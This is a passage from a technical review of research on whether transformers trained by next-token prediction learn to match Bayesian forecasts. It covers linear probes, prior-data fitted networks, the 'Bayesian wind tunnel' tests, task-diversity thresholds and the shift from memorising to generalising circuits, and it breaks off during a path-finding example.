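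Such a shape can also arise when each feature just responds to a different kind of context. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of the test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. The test is most informative in the middle of the shape, where the model would be uncertain between states. The group for grammatical person passed only near the corners, although it was the only group that also did well when Levinson altered the activations. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

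In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) produced fairly natural text for which the correct posterior could be calculated. A smaller Gemma model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was the latent variable. The directions were arranged in an imaginary ring, and after about 20 tokens on average, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. To calculate the exact posterior over directions, Jerpelea compared the probabilities that Gemma gave each token under all eight.

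A new transformer with 110 million weights then learned from the text alone. A probe on its activations predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior and 12.5% for guessing. So a network trained on realistic text can encode a latent variable that affects each token only slightly, though far less precisely than with the purely artificial processes.

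Jerpelea also trained a transformer on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. This transformer could not learn the ring, but the probe reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the original documents, because recent tokens are enough to identify a direction once it has been active for a while. The two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help. So only the difference in R² between 0.49 and 0.41 is evidence that the first transformer had learned how the latent variable moves.

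### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that the network has arranged information so that a weighted sum of its activations is enough to recover the posterior. This is more informative than showing that the activations contain everything needed to calculate the posterior, since the tokens in the prompt already do. The result is less impressive if a weighted sum would work nearly as well without training, so the probe's score should always come with a comparison, such as the 0.45 for Ray and colleagues' untrained network or the 85.8% for separate word vectors in the topic experiment.

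The comparison also has to involve a plausible alternative to the posterior. Zhang, Li and Griffiths made such a comparison in four-state hidden Markov models. Their probe recovered the most likely next state under the posterior 90.8% of the time, but the corresponding state on the single most likely path through the whole sequence only 59.8% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence for the posterior than it looks, because the path also depends on tokens that the network had not yet processed. With activations that included the relevant token, the figures were 86.5% for the posterior and 80.8% for the path.

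A low score doesn't show that the information is missing. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts the process with two random bits but doesn't encode its belief states linearly. Information can also be spread over several layers or lie along a curve, as it did in Llama.

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Showing that requires experiments that alter the activations, such as those on networks trained on the board game Othello. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updating, and a probe alone often couldn't establish this. With the two coins in the bag, the log odds are 1.39 times the lead of heads over tails, so a linear probe for the log odds would score perfectly on a network that had only counted heads and tails.

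## Tests on problems with a known Bayesian answer

A researcher who chooses the sources and the prior can compare a trained network with the exact Bayesian forecast. The researcher trains a network on sequences from many sources, fixes its weights, gives it sequences from new sources, and measures

gap = average of log₂ (Bayesian probability of the next token / network's probability of it).

If the new sources come from the same prior as the training sources, the expected gap is the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the network's. In the earlier two-coin example, the add-one rule had a gap of 0.014 nats (0.020 bits) after heads, heads, tails.

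A small gap between a model's estimates and the Bayesian ones means little if every sensible method would also have a small gap. To address this, *Universal priors* (2026) tested a transformer that estimates many unknown quantities at once, using cases in which even the exact Bayesian estimator made sizeable errors compared with an estimator given the true prior. The transformer's estimates differed from the Bayesian ones by very little relative to those errors, so it reproduced the Bayesian estimator's errors as well as its accurate estimates.

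### Prior-data fitted networks

This line of work began as a way to speed up Bayesian statistics. For most realistic priors, nobody can calculate the posterior predictive distribution exactly, and good approximations can be slow. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained a transformer to output the distribution directly. Their method needs only a program that can generate data from the prior:

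1. Draw a source from the prior and generate a data set of inputs and labels.
2. Hide some of the labels and give the network everything else.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss on the hidden labels, then repeat with a new source.

The result is called a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Its expected loss is a constant plus its KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast, for the same reason as in next-token prediction.

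"Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" first tested prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) on Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves. With a fixed Gaussian process, the exact forecast has a formula, and the network's averages and error bars were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match improved as the network trained on more data sets. The paper then made the smoothness and scale of the curves unknown too, which leaves no exact formula. Methods can still be compared, because the one with the lowest average log loss on data from the prior must be closest to the Bayesian forecast. The PFN had a lower loss than two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, not counting its training.

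The best-known descendants are the TabPFN models, which predict a missing column in a table. The first version could handle 1,000 rows. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Those trees had been the default method for tables for decades. The version released in September 2026 handles a million rows and ranks first among 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied the two latest versions to chemistry without changing their weights, although they had been pretrained only on artificial tables from randomly constructed causal models.

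TabPFN-3.5 performs worse when the test rows differ systematically from the training rows, for example because they come from a different hospital or a later date. Tuned conventional networks still lead on such data and on very large tables. Prior Labs narrowed the gap partly by adding more tables of this kind to the synthetic prior, a fix that follows from the Bayesian account. But real tables have no known prior, so we can't tell from a high rank on TabArena how close the forecasts are to Bayesian ones.

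Müller and colleagues' PFN also differs from a language model in that it has no position information, treats the data as an unordered set, and predicts only the hidden labels. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, came closer to language modelling by training a small version of GPT-2, with one-way attention, on sequences of data points. They also varied the prior. Each sequence began with 20 complete data sets whose regression coefficients came from one prior, followed by a new data set from the same prior. The network had to infer the prior from the first 20 data sets and the new coefficients from the new data set. Its forecasts closely matched those of a Bayesian who received the same data and knew the general form of the prior.

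These networks output forecasts, so getting a posterior from them requires an additional method, such as predictive Monte Carlo. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) instead built a transformer that outputs samples from the posterior. They report that its samples were similar in quality to those of standard methods.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

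Agarwal and colleagues call their tests "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the tests, like wind tunnels, provide controlled conditions. In one test, each sequence uses a new code that pairs 20 input symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs. The sequence reveals the pairs one at a time, and a transformer with 2.7 million weights predicts each output before it appears. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many for the transformer to memorise.

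With V symbols, the outputs revealed before the k-th pair are ruled out and the other V − k + 1 are equally likely. The entropy of the Bayesian forecast is therefore

log₂(V − k + 1),

which falls like a staircase as the sequence continues. It is 4.32 bits for the first output, 4.25 for the second, 1.58 for the eighteenth and 1 for the nineteenth. (Agarwal and colleagues say that each revealed pair removes one bit, but by their own formula the steps range from 0.07 to 0.58 bits.)

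The transformer's entropy was within 0.003 bits of the staircase on average. Two forecasts can have the same entropy but favour different outputs, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence. It was 0.0008 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) for inputs that had not appeared before, and below 0.000001 nats for repeated inputs, where the answer is already in the sequence.

The match is impressive, but the task is easier than the number of codes suggests, because the Bayesian forecast for a new input depends only on which outputs have already appeared. A network can exclude those outputs and divide the probability evenly among the rest, without representing any of the codes.

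The other main test is Bayesian filtering in a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence has new probabilities of moving between states and of emitting each symbol. After training on sequences of 20 symbols, the transformer had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. The error grew smoothly past position 20.

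A variant trained without attention in its last two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits on sequences of length 20, the training length, but 0.56 bits at length 30 and 1.79 bits at length 50. Two networks can therefore both look Bayesian at the training length even though only one has learned a procedure that works on longer sequences.

### Does the filtering task test next-token training?

Each filtering sequence starts with a header that encodes the transition and emission probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current hidden state. This is still inference, but ordinary text has no such header. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, the network instead had to learn the process from its tokens during training.

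It is also unclear what the network learned to predict. Agarwal and colleagues say in the theoretical part of their paper that it predicts the next observation, but in describing the experiment they give the training target at each position as p(sₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the posterior over the hidden state given the observations so far. Training on that target would require either the true hidden states or the correct posteriors, and next-token training provides neither. If the description of the experiment is right, the result shows that a transformer can learn to filter when training directly rewards the correct posterior, but not that it would learn to do so by predicting tokens.

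Other details are also inconsistent. The header as described omits the probabilities of the initial states. The exact posterior depends on these probabilities, which also change from sequence to sequence. The transformer's error is 0.000075 bits in the main result but 0.049 bits in the comparison with other networks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to a version optimised for the task, although the two versions have nearly the same number of weights. They also report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats, which limits the summed differences between the two forecasts to about 0.015 on average, yet their total variation distance, normally half that sum, is 0.018. The code task is better evidence about next-token training because it has neither a header nor hidden-state targets.

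### Transformers compared with other networks

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, LSTM and MLP networks on the same tasks. Mamba and the LSTM compress the past into a running memory, which Mamba updates by a more flexible rule. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain feed-forward network that receives all the earlier tokens at once. In an additional task, associative recall, the networks received 16 pairs of symbols and then had to give the partner of one of them.

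| Network | Entropy error on secret codes (bits) | Entropy error on filtering (bits) | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference consists of three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving stored information by its content. They argue that transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none.

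The theory fits the table, but the table has only one main task for each ability, so it is a weak test of the theory. Recall also involves no uncertainty once the pair has appeared, so it tests memory more than Bayesian inference. Mamba mostly succeeded, scoring 97.8%, though it needed 2.5 times as much training as the transformer.

The LSTM may have failed at filtering because of how it was trained rather than because of a limit in its architecture. To update a belief state, a network needs only the previous belief state, the new symbol and the probabilities from the header, and a running memory could hold all of these. Agarwal and colleagues limit the finding to their training procedure. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, which also used hidden Markov models, LSTMs did better than transformers at in-context learning. The comparison does show that a suitable loss is not enough, because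 all four networks were trained to minimise log loss and some still ended up far from the Bayesian forecast.

### Learning structure that no token reveals

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on next-token prediction alone, with no headers in the sequences and no labels for hidden states. They compare each transformer with "informed Bayes", a Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and the prior but not which source produced the sequence.

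Their hardest family resembles a deck of 16 cards, each with one of two colours and one of eight numbers. The next card's colour depends only on the current colour, and its number only on the current number. The predictor receives only arbitrary labels for the 16 cards, and both the assignment of labels to cards and the transition probabilities change with every sequence.

A predictor that treats the labels as unrelated has to estimate 240 probabilities. A predictor with information about which labels share a colour or a number has to estimate only 58, because what follows one card is also evidence about what follows others. Informed Bayes weights each of the 259,459,200 distinct ways of assigning the labels by its posterior probability.

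Feder and Urbanke measure regret, which is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the sequence's actual transition probabilities and labelling. After 1,024 tokens, the regrets were as follows, with two values where they trained two networks from different random seeds:

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed Bayes | – | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformer | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 |
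| Four-layer transformer | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| Two-layer transformer | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| Two-layer transformer | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian that treats the labels as unrelated | – | 0.124 |

The two-layer transformers did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores colours and numbers. They predicted well, but their loss is not evidence that they had found the hidden structure. The eight-layer transformers must have found most of it, since no predictor that ignores it could reach 0.040 on average. The two four-layer transformers differed only in their random seeds, yet one had nearly twice the regret of the other. Finding the structure lowers log loss, but whether training finds it may depend partly on the random seed.

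Even the eight-layer transformers were further from informed Bayes earlier in the sequence. After 256 tokens, the gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits. Over the whole sequence, they lost 8.5 to 9.6 bits more than informed Bayes, which itself loses 27.5 bits because it doesn't know the labelling. Feder and Urbanke changed the number of layers, the width and the training schedule together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

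### Four predictions

A network could match the Bayesian forecast on ordinary test sequences for many reasons, so Feder and Urbanke worked out how informed Bayes would behave in four less familiar situations and checked whether trained transformers behaved the same way.

One test was whether a transformer would fail as badly as informed Bayes when its assumptions were wrong. They trained it on 64 labels, each standing for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, with the same labelling throughout. They then scrambled the labels. Informed Bayes can't adapt, because its prior contains only sources in which the two numbers, read with the old labelling, change independently. Its regret should approach

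H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is entropy, U and V are the two numbers that the old labelling assigns to the current token, and U′ and V′ are those it assigns to the next one. The formula measures how much predictive information is lost by treating the numbers as independent. For one group of sources, it gives 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer had 2.309.

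This is a very large error. The predicted regret corresponds to a loss of 5.34 bits per token, compared with 6 bits for guessing evenly among the 64 labels and 3.11 bits for someone who knows the source. The transformer could have done much better by treating the labels as unrelated symbols and learning from the sequence. It didn't, which is strong evidence that it had learned to assume the two numbers change independently.

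In another test, the transition probabilities for one or both numbers changed after 256 tokens. Because informed Bayes treats the numbers separately, the penalty for two changes should be exactly twice the penalty for one. At 1,024 tokens, the transformer's penalty was 0.173 bits for one change and 0.350 for two, close to the predicted 0.345. Any predictor that treats the numbers separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it doesn't distinguish Bayesian updating from other such methods. The transformer's regret also stayed close to that of informed Bayes as both adapted, which is more specific evidence.

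Feder and Urbanke also looked at forecasts made when a token appears for the first time. In one family of sources, knowing what followed other tokens helps with this forecast. There, informed Bayes saved 0.799 bits compared with an even guess, and the transformer saved 0.793. In the family where that information doesn't help, a transformer trained on that family correctly guessed almost evenly.

The remaining prediction was about when it helps to learn which token follows which. One transformer trained on normal sequences and another on the same sequences in shuffled order, which preserves how often each token occurs but not what follows it. For sources in which order carries no information, the transformer trained on normal sequences did slightly worse than the other, as predicted. For one kind of source in which order matters, it did better by 0.263 bits per token after 64 tokens. Informed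 Bayes outperformed a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies by nearly the same amount, 0.262 bits.

This close agreement can fail on unfamiliar data. Feder and Urbanke took a transformer trained on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time and tested it on a 40% coin. After 256 flips, the transformer had a lower regret than informed Bayes, 0.130 bits compared with 0.151. Zhu and colleagues found that when the true prior lay outside the training range and data were scarce, their network did better than a Bayesian predictor that used the training assumptions. A network can do better than informed Bayes in such cases because the training prior is wrong for them, but it is then not computing the same function.

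### Attention for counting, feed-forward layers for forecasting

Feder and Urbanke explain the match by splitting the Bayesian forecast into two steps,

forecast = F(S(past tokens)),

where S is a sufficient statistic, such as a set of counts, and F turns it into probabilities. They suggest that attention computes S and the feed-forward layers learn F.

Suppose that the next token depends only on the current one, and that every table of transition probabilities is equally likely. Attention can find the earlier occurrences of the current token and average the tokens that followed them. If one token followed in 2 out of 3 cases, the average is 67%, the same as for 20 out of 30. The Bayesian forecast, given by the add-one rule, also depends on the number of cases. With 64 possible tokens, it is (2 + 1) / (3 + 64), or 4%, in the first case and 22% in the second.

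The network therefore also needs the number of occurrences. It can get this by always giving some attention to the first token in the sequence. If that token gets the same weight as each match, its share of the attention is 25% with three matches and about 3% with 30. The feed-forward layers can then combine the average and this share into a forecast.

The right F depends on the prior, so the network must learn F from data. For example, the same counts of heads and tails lead to different forecasts for the two-coin bag and the uniform one.

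The cards require more steps. The network has to count what follows each label, compare the counts to find labels that share a colour or a number, and then pool the evidence from those labels. This would explain why two layers weren't enough, and why the gap was largest after 256 tokens, when there is enough evidence to favour some labellings but not enough to identify the right one. At that point the forecast depends on averaging over many labellings, which is presumably the hardest part to imitate.

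Feder and Urbanke call these explanations hypotheses and didn't examine the activations. Agarwal and colleagues examined them, and also conclude that attention selects information while the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. In the secret-code task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. These removals show that the network depends on these parts, but not what they compute.

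Their evidence about the feed-forward layers is that probes for the entropy of the correct posterior reportedly improved most after those layers. However, the caption of the relevant plot contradicts itself about which direction counts as an improvement. Many different posteriors can also have the same entropy. Piotrowski and colleagues' finding that a feed-forward layer corrects a sum computed by attention is more direct support, although it comes from one-layer networks on a single process.

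### From synthetic sequences to text

These experiments show that ordinary next-token training can teach a small transformer to make nearly the same predictions as Bayesian inference, even when it must infer hidden structure anew in each sequence. So next-token prediction can teach a network more than which tokens tend to follow which. But as Feder and Urbanke note, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

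The experiments are also much less informative about whether a language model learns to do this from text. Feder and Urbanke's largest networks have 26 million weights, and their vocabularies have at most 64 tokens. More importantly, their eight-layer networks each trained on 25.6 million sequences of 1,025 tokens, or about 26 billion tokens, all with the same kind of hidden structure. Language models train on far more text, but that text contains a huge variety of structure, much of it rare. The two-layer results show that a network can predict well while missing the structure, and a language model might do the same wherever the structure is rare or learning it would reduce the loss only slightly.

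Every training sequence in these experiments also came from a fresh source in a fixed family. Natural text has no known family or prior, and popular documents appear many times. Feder and Urbanke expect models to stop matching informed Bayes when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. Other researchers have found departures from Bayes in synthetic tests with a limited number of training tasks.

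The comparison suggests some qualitative tests for language models even when the prior is unknown. If a model behaves like informed Bayes, a longer prompt should not fully compensate for a mismatch between the text's structure and the training family. The model should also adapt slowly when the source changes partway through a prompt if its training text rarely contained such changes, because it will keep treating the earlier tokens as evidence about the new source.

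## When trained networks depart from the Bayesian answer

The predictor with the lowest expected log loss uses Bayesian inference, with the mix of sources in the training data as its prior. Trained networks depart from its forecasts when training leaves them with weights that have a higher loss, or when the forecasts take more computation than the networks can do. They also depart on inputs that never occur in training, where their predictions don't affect the expected loss. Sometimes these departures make the networks better at new tasks.

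### Learning from a limited list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example pairs eight input numbers with an output, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight coefficients in that sum are the latent variable, and one set of coefficients is a task. Before training, they drew a list of tasks from a bell curve. Every training sequence used a task from this list, but the network never received the list.

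Two Bayesian predictors served as benchmarks for the network. The first has the list as its prior, so it weights each listed task by how well that task fits the examples so far. It has the lowest possible training loss, measured here as squared error. The second has the whole bell curve as its prior, and its predictions are those of ridge regression, a standard method that pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero.

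Suppose there is only one coefficient, the list contains the values 1 and 4, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. After one example with input 1 and output 2, the list-based Bayesian estimates the coefficient as 1.01 and ridge regression estimates it as 1.6. After ten such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 1.95. If the true coefficient is 2, which is not on the list, the list-based Bayesian never finds it. The list helps when the true coefficient is on it. For example, if the coefficient is 1 and the first output is 1, the list-based Bayesian estimates 1.00 after that one example, while ridge regression estimates 0.8.

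With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the list-based Bayesian. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. To test whether too little training explained this, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task. With lists of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, more training brought the network closer to the list-based Bayesian. With 33,000 tasks or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, although the list-based forecasts would have had a lower training loss. The task-diversity threshold is their name for the number of tasks at which the effect of more training switches.

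Two results suggest that the network had not just memorised a rough version of the list. First, the researchers replaced each listed task with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than predictions based on this blurred list. Second, the threshold rose only in proportion to the number of coefficients, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients to about 66,000 for 32, whereas a list that covered the possible tasks densely would have to grow exponentially.

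### Generalising first and memorising later

With shorter lists, the same network can resemble each of the two Bayesians at different points in training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on lists of different lengths. With 16 to 128 tasks, its error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised in the list, a pattern called transient generalisation. With 362 tasks or more, the network came to behave like ridge regression and continued to do so. Raventós and colleagues had found a far higher threshold with a deeper network, and had also found that adding layers to a small network raised the threshold.

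Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights, which is separate from any inference the network makes about a prompt. After n training samples, the log odds in favour of the simpler of two solutions are approximately

(complexity gap) × log n − (loss gap) × n.

The second term grows faster, so the simpler solution is favoured at first and the more accurate one later. If the complexity gap is 20 and the loss gap is 0.01, the switch comes after about 20,000 samples. If the loss gap is 0.001, it comes after about 250,000. A longer list makes the list-based solution more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, and both effects delay the switch.

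Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights, so the analogy between them needs evidence. Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. As expected, the list-based solution grew more complex with the length of the list, and passed ridge regression at about the length where transient generalisation began. But once the list exceeded 32 tasks, its estimated complexity unexpectedly stopped rising. The formula also implies that networks always adopt the list-based solution eventually, but networks trained on long lists never left ridge regression, for reasons the paper leaves open.

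Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula for the network's forecasts. They model each forecast as a weighted average,

w × (list-based forecast) + (1 − w) × (general forecast),

with

log (w / (1 − w)) = γ · N^(1−α) · (loss gap) − (complexity penalty).

N is the number of training steps. To estimate the penalty, the researchers compressed the code and data that each forecaster needs and raised the compressed file sizes to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the network's behaviour. Across many configurations, the formula reproduced the forecasts of transformers trained on regression with an average R² of 0.97, and did about as well on draws from urns. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network specialises grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last few networks specialised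 later than the formula implied.

This is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers, but the evaluation used sequences from the listed tasks, so it doesn't show that the formula works for new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about long lists. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many urns drifted slowly towards the list-based forecasts. Raventós and colleagues had trained a small network for four times as long and found no change in the threshold. Both could be right, since the experiments used different tasks and a slow enough drift would be hard to detect.

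### Non-Bayesian, or Bayesian with another prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it doesn't match the prior in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for a learner that expects tasks to come from the whole bell curve, and a learner that prefers simple solutions can also be rational in choosing it.

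The bell curve was part of the experiment from the start, so this reply doesn't rely on a prior chosen afterwards to fit the network. When Raventós and colleagues instead drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks trained on enough tasks approached the best forecasts for that distribution. So they had not simply defaulted to ridge regression. They seem to have learned the general shape of the prior from a limited sample of tasks. A statistician would want that, but by the log-loss argument, they should have used the list of training tasks as their prior.

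The reply doesn't work for networks partway between the two solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues' weight w depends on training but not on the prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure whether the task came from the list would update that weight with every example. Suppose the list contains a single coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the general forecast follows the add-one rule, and w is one half. The probability of heads then tails is 0.70 × 0.217 = 0.152, and the probability of tails then heads is 0.30 × 0.617 = 0.185. A Bayesian with any prior over coins would give both orders the same probability, so if the formula is right, a network in transition averages two Bayesian forecasts but its own forecasts aren't Bayesian.

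### Two circuits and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the parts of a network that produce the two kinds of forecast. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of ten-state Markov chains. In networks that generalise, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. This mechanism, called an induction head, works for any chain.

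Networks that memorise use a different circuit. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes into one vector, and the last feed-forward layer combines that vector with the current state to make the forecast. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's forecasts followed that chain. Linear probes also suggested that the vector encodes the posterior over the listed chains rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence. So this network uses a posterior to make forecasts that are Bayesian with respect to the training data.

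The induction head takes about the same time to form however long the list of chains is, while memorising takes longer for longer lists, so the length of the list affects which circuit forms first. The two take about equally long at about 94 chains, where networks that differed only in their random seeds ended up with different circuits. This threshold doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, and rose tenfold when they helped the memorising circuit by supplying the identity of the active chain.

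A network trained on more than 94 chains can still switch to memorising later in training. The delay grew so steeply with the number of chains that they estimate it becomes infinite at about 7,000. They attribute this second threshold to the network's limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that produces the forecast lowered the threshold about tenfold. This may answer the question Carroll and colleagues left open, although 7,000 is extrapolated from experiments with fewer chains, and the task was different.

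### Inputs that training hardly constrains

A listed task and a new task from the same bell curve still look much alike, but some prompts are so unlike the training data that even a large error on them would barely affect the training loss. *A Research Question*, an undated online note, gives the example of a model trained on sequences in which one of two tokens appears either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, then tested on a sequence in which it appears half the time. About one in 4,500 training sequences of 100 tokens has exactly 50 of each, so training provides some evidence about short balanced prompts. It provides practically none about long ones, because only about one in 10²⁷ sequences of 1,000 tokens is evenly balanced.

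As in the earlier example of a fair coin, a Bayesian with the training prior becomes confident in one of two wrong sources. Once one token has appeared ten more times than the other, the odds between those sources reach 1,024 to 1. The Bayesian then gives that token a 66.6% chance of coming next, and the average loss on a balanced source is 0.752. One remedy is tempered Bayesian inference, which gives each observation less weight. If each observation counts for a tenth as much, the same lead gives odds of only 2 to 1, a forecast of 55.6%, and a loss of 0.699, close to the minimum of 0.693.

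*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports small experiments in which transformers were less likely than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single source, and compares this to tempering. This fits with the result for Feder and Urbanke's transformer, which had lower regret than informed Bayes on a coin it had not been trained on. But the training objective does not reward this tempering, so it could be a lucky side effect of imperfect learning, and another network might behave differently.

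Ujváry and colleagues also report that transformers can combine rules correctly on prompts with zero probability under every training source, for which the posterior is undefined. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) had already studied this kind of generalisation in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, where a prompt breaks one rule of an artificial language and the model may still follow another. The earlier example from Reizinger and colleagues, with strings of a's and b's, is an instance of this. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a closely related conference abstract, suggests that the networks learn general algorithms as well as fitting the training mixture.

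Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference "using only the training data" can explain such behaviour. The qualification matters because a Bayesian whose prior treated the two rules as separate would have a well-defined posterior after a prompt that broke one of them. That prior would have to come from the network's inductive biases, because the training data never contain one rule without the other.

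A network that generalises to unfamiliar inputs may still be doing Bayesian inference. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives examples, on simple tasks, of surprising generalisations that the Bayesian account predicts, because a posterior can combine sources in ways that no training sequence did. For example, weighting the 2/3 and 1/3 sources equally gives 50%, a forecast neither source would give. The paper also notes that the posterior can be poor on unfamiliar inputs and that networks don't approximate it equally well everywhere.

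### Structure that training fails to find

Networks can also miss the Bayesian answer on the kind of data they were trained on. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extends the secret-code test from the 2025 wind tunnels. Half of the sequences use an arbitrary code that pairs 16 inputs with 16 outputs. The other half use a simple rule, such as adding the same number to every input and wrapping around after 15. The network has to infer whether there is a rule and, if so, which one.

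The first pair shows what the added number would be, but provides no evidence that there is a rule. If the second pair fits, the odds in favour of a rule rise to 15 to 1, because an arbitrary code would fit with probability 1/15. A third fitting pair multiplies the odds by 14, which brings the probability of a rule to 99.5%. If there is a rule, the Bayesian's loss on the next output is then only 0.006 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for a network that merely excludes outputs already used. Finding the rule would therefore greatly reduce that network's loss.

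Dalal and colleagues trained transformers with 2.8 million weights on several rules. In one condition each token had the same meaning in every sequence. In the other, the tokens changed meaning from sequence to sequence. For addition, a header at the start of each sequence gave the new meanings. The table shows the average error in the entropy of the network's forecasts:

| Rule | Fixed meanings (bits) | Changing meanings (bits) |
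|---|---|---|
| Add a number | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a number | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiply, then add | 1.11 | Failed (no figure given) |
| Swap symbols in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |

Swapping needs no arithmetic, because if A becomes B, then B must become A, whatever the symbols mean. Networks also learned to distinguish swaps from cycles of three symbols, with an average error of about 0.001 in the probability of each kind of rule. So they can compare hypotheses precisely when the evidence is easy to extract.

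When the tokens' meanings changed between sequences, a network with 316 million weights did hardly better at addition than the small one, with an error of 1.17 bits. A network could learn to read the header, since one trained only to translate tokens with it reached 100% accuracy. But a network that had to translate a token and then add a given number reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When arbitrary tokens kept the same meanings across sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. The difficulty was therefore in learning to connect the header to the arithmetic.

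All these networks were tested on the kind of data they had trained on. Only one test used unfamiliar inputs. A network that had learned addition with fixed meanings received sequences with changing meanings and a header, and its error rose from 0.008 to 1.42 bits. This network had never needed to use a header, so its failure is less surprising than the failures of networks trained with one.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that "multiply, then add" is too hard for the network because finding the multiplier requires division. But finding the multiplier also requires division when the rule is multiplication alone, and the network learned that rule. It may have learned multiplication in the same way as addition, because multiplying the numbers 1 to 16 and keeping the remainder after division by 17 is equivalent to adding with different labels. No relabelling turns the combined rule into addition,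 which could explain why it was harder. The combined rule may also just take longer to learn. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the longer training or the training schedule that had helped with addition, which started with 95% rule-based sequences and gradually lowered the share to half. Without that schedule, the network showed no sign of detecting addition for 80,000 steps.

### A shortcut in a path-finding task

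In these experiments, the networks missed a complicated rule. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task that looks easy but becomes hard because of next-token training. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

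Suppose five arms of four nodes each extend from a centre, node 7, and the correct path continues 12, 3, 41, 9. To choose 12 over the first nodes of the other arms, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, 9, to 41, then 3, then 12. The prompt contains the goal and everything else the model needs, so the correct forecast gives 12 a probability of 100%.

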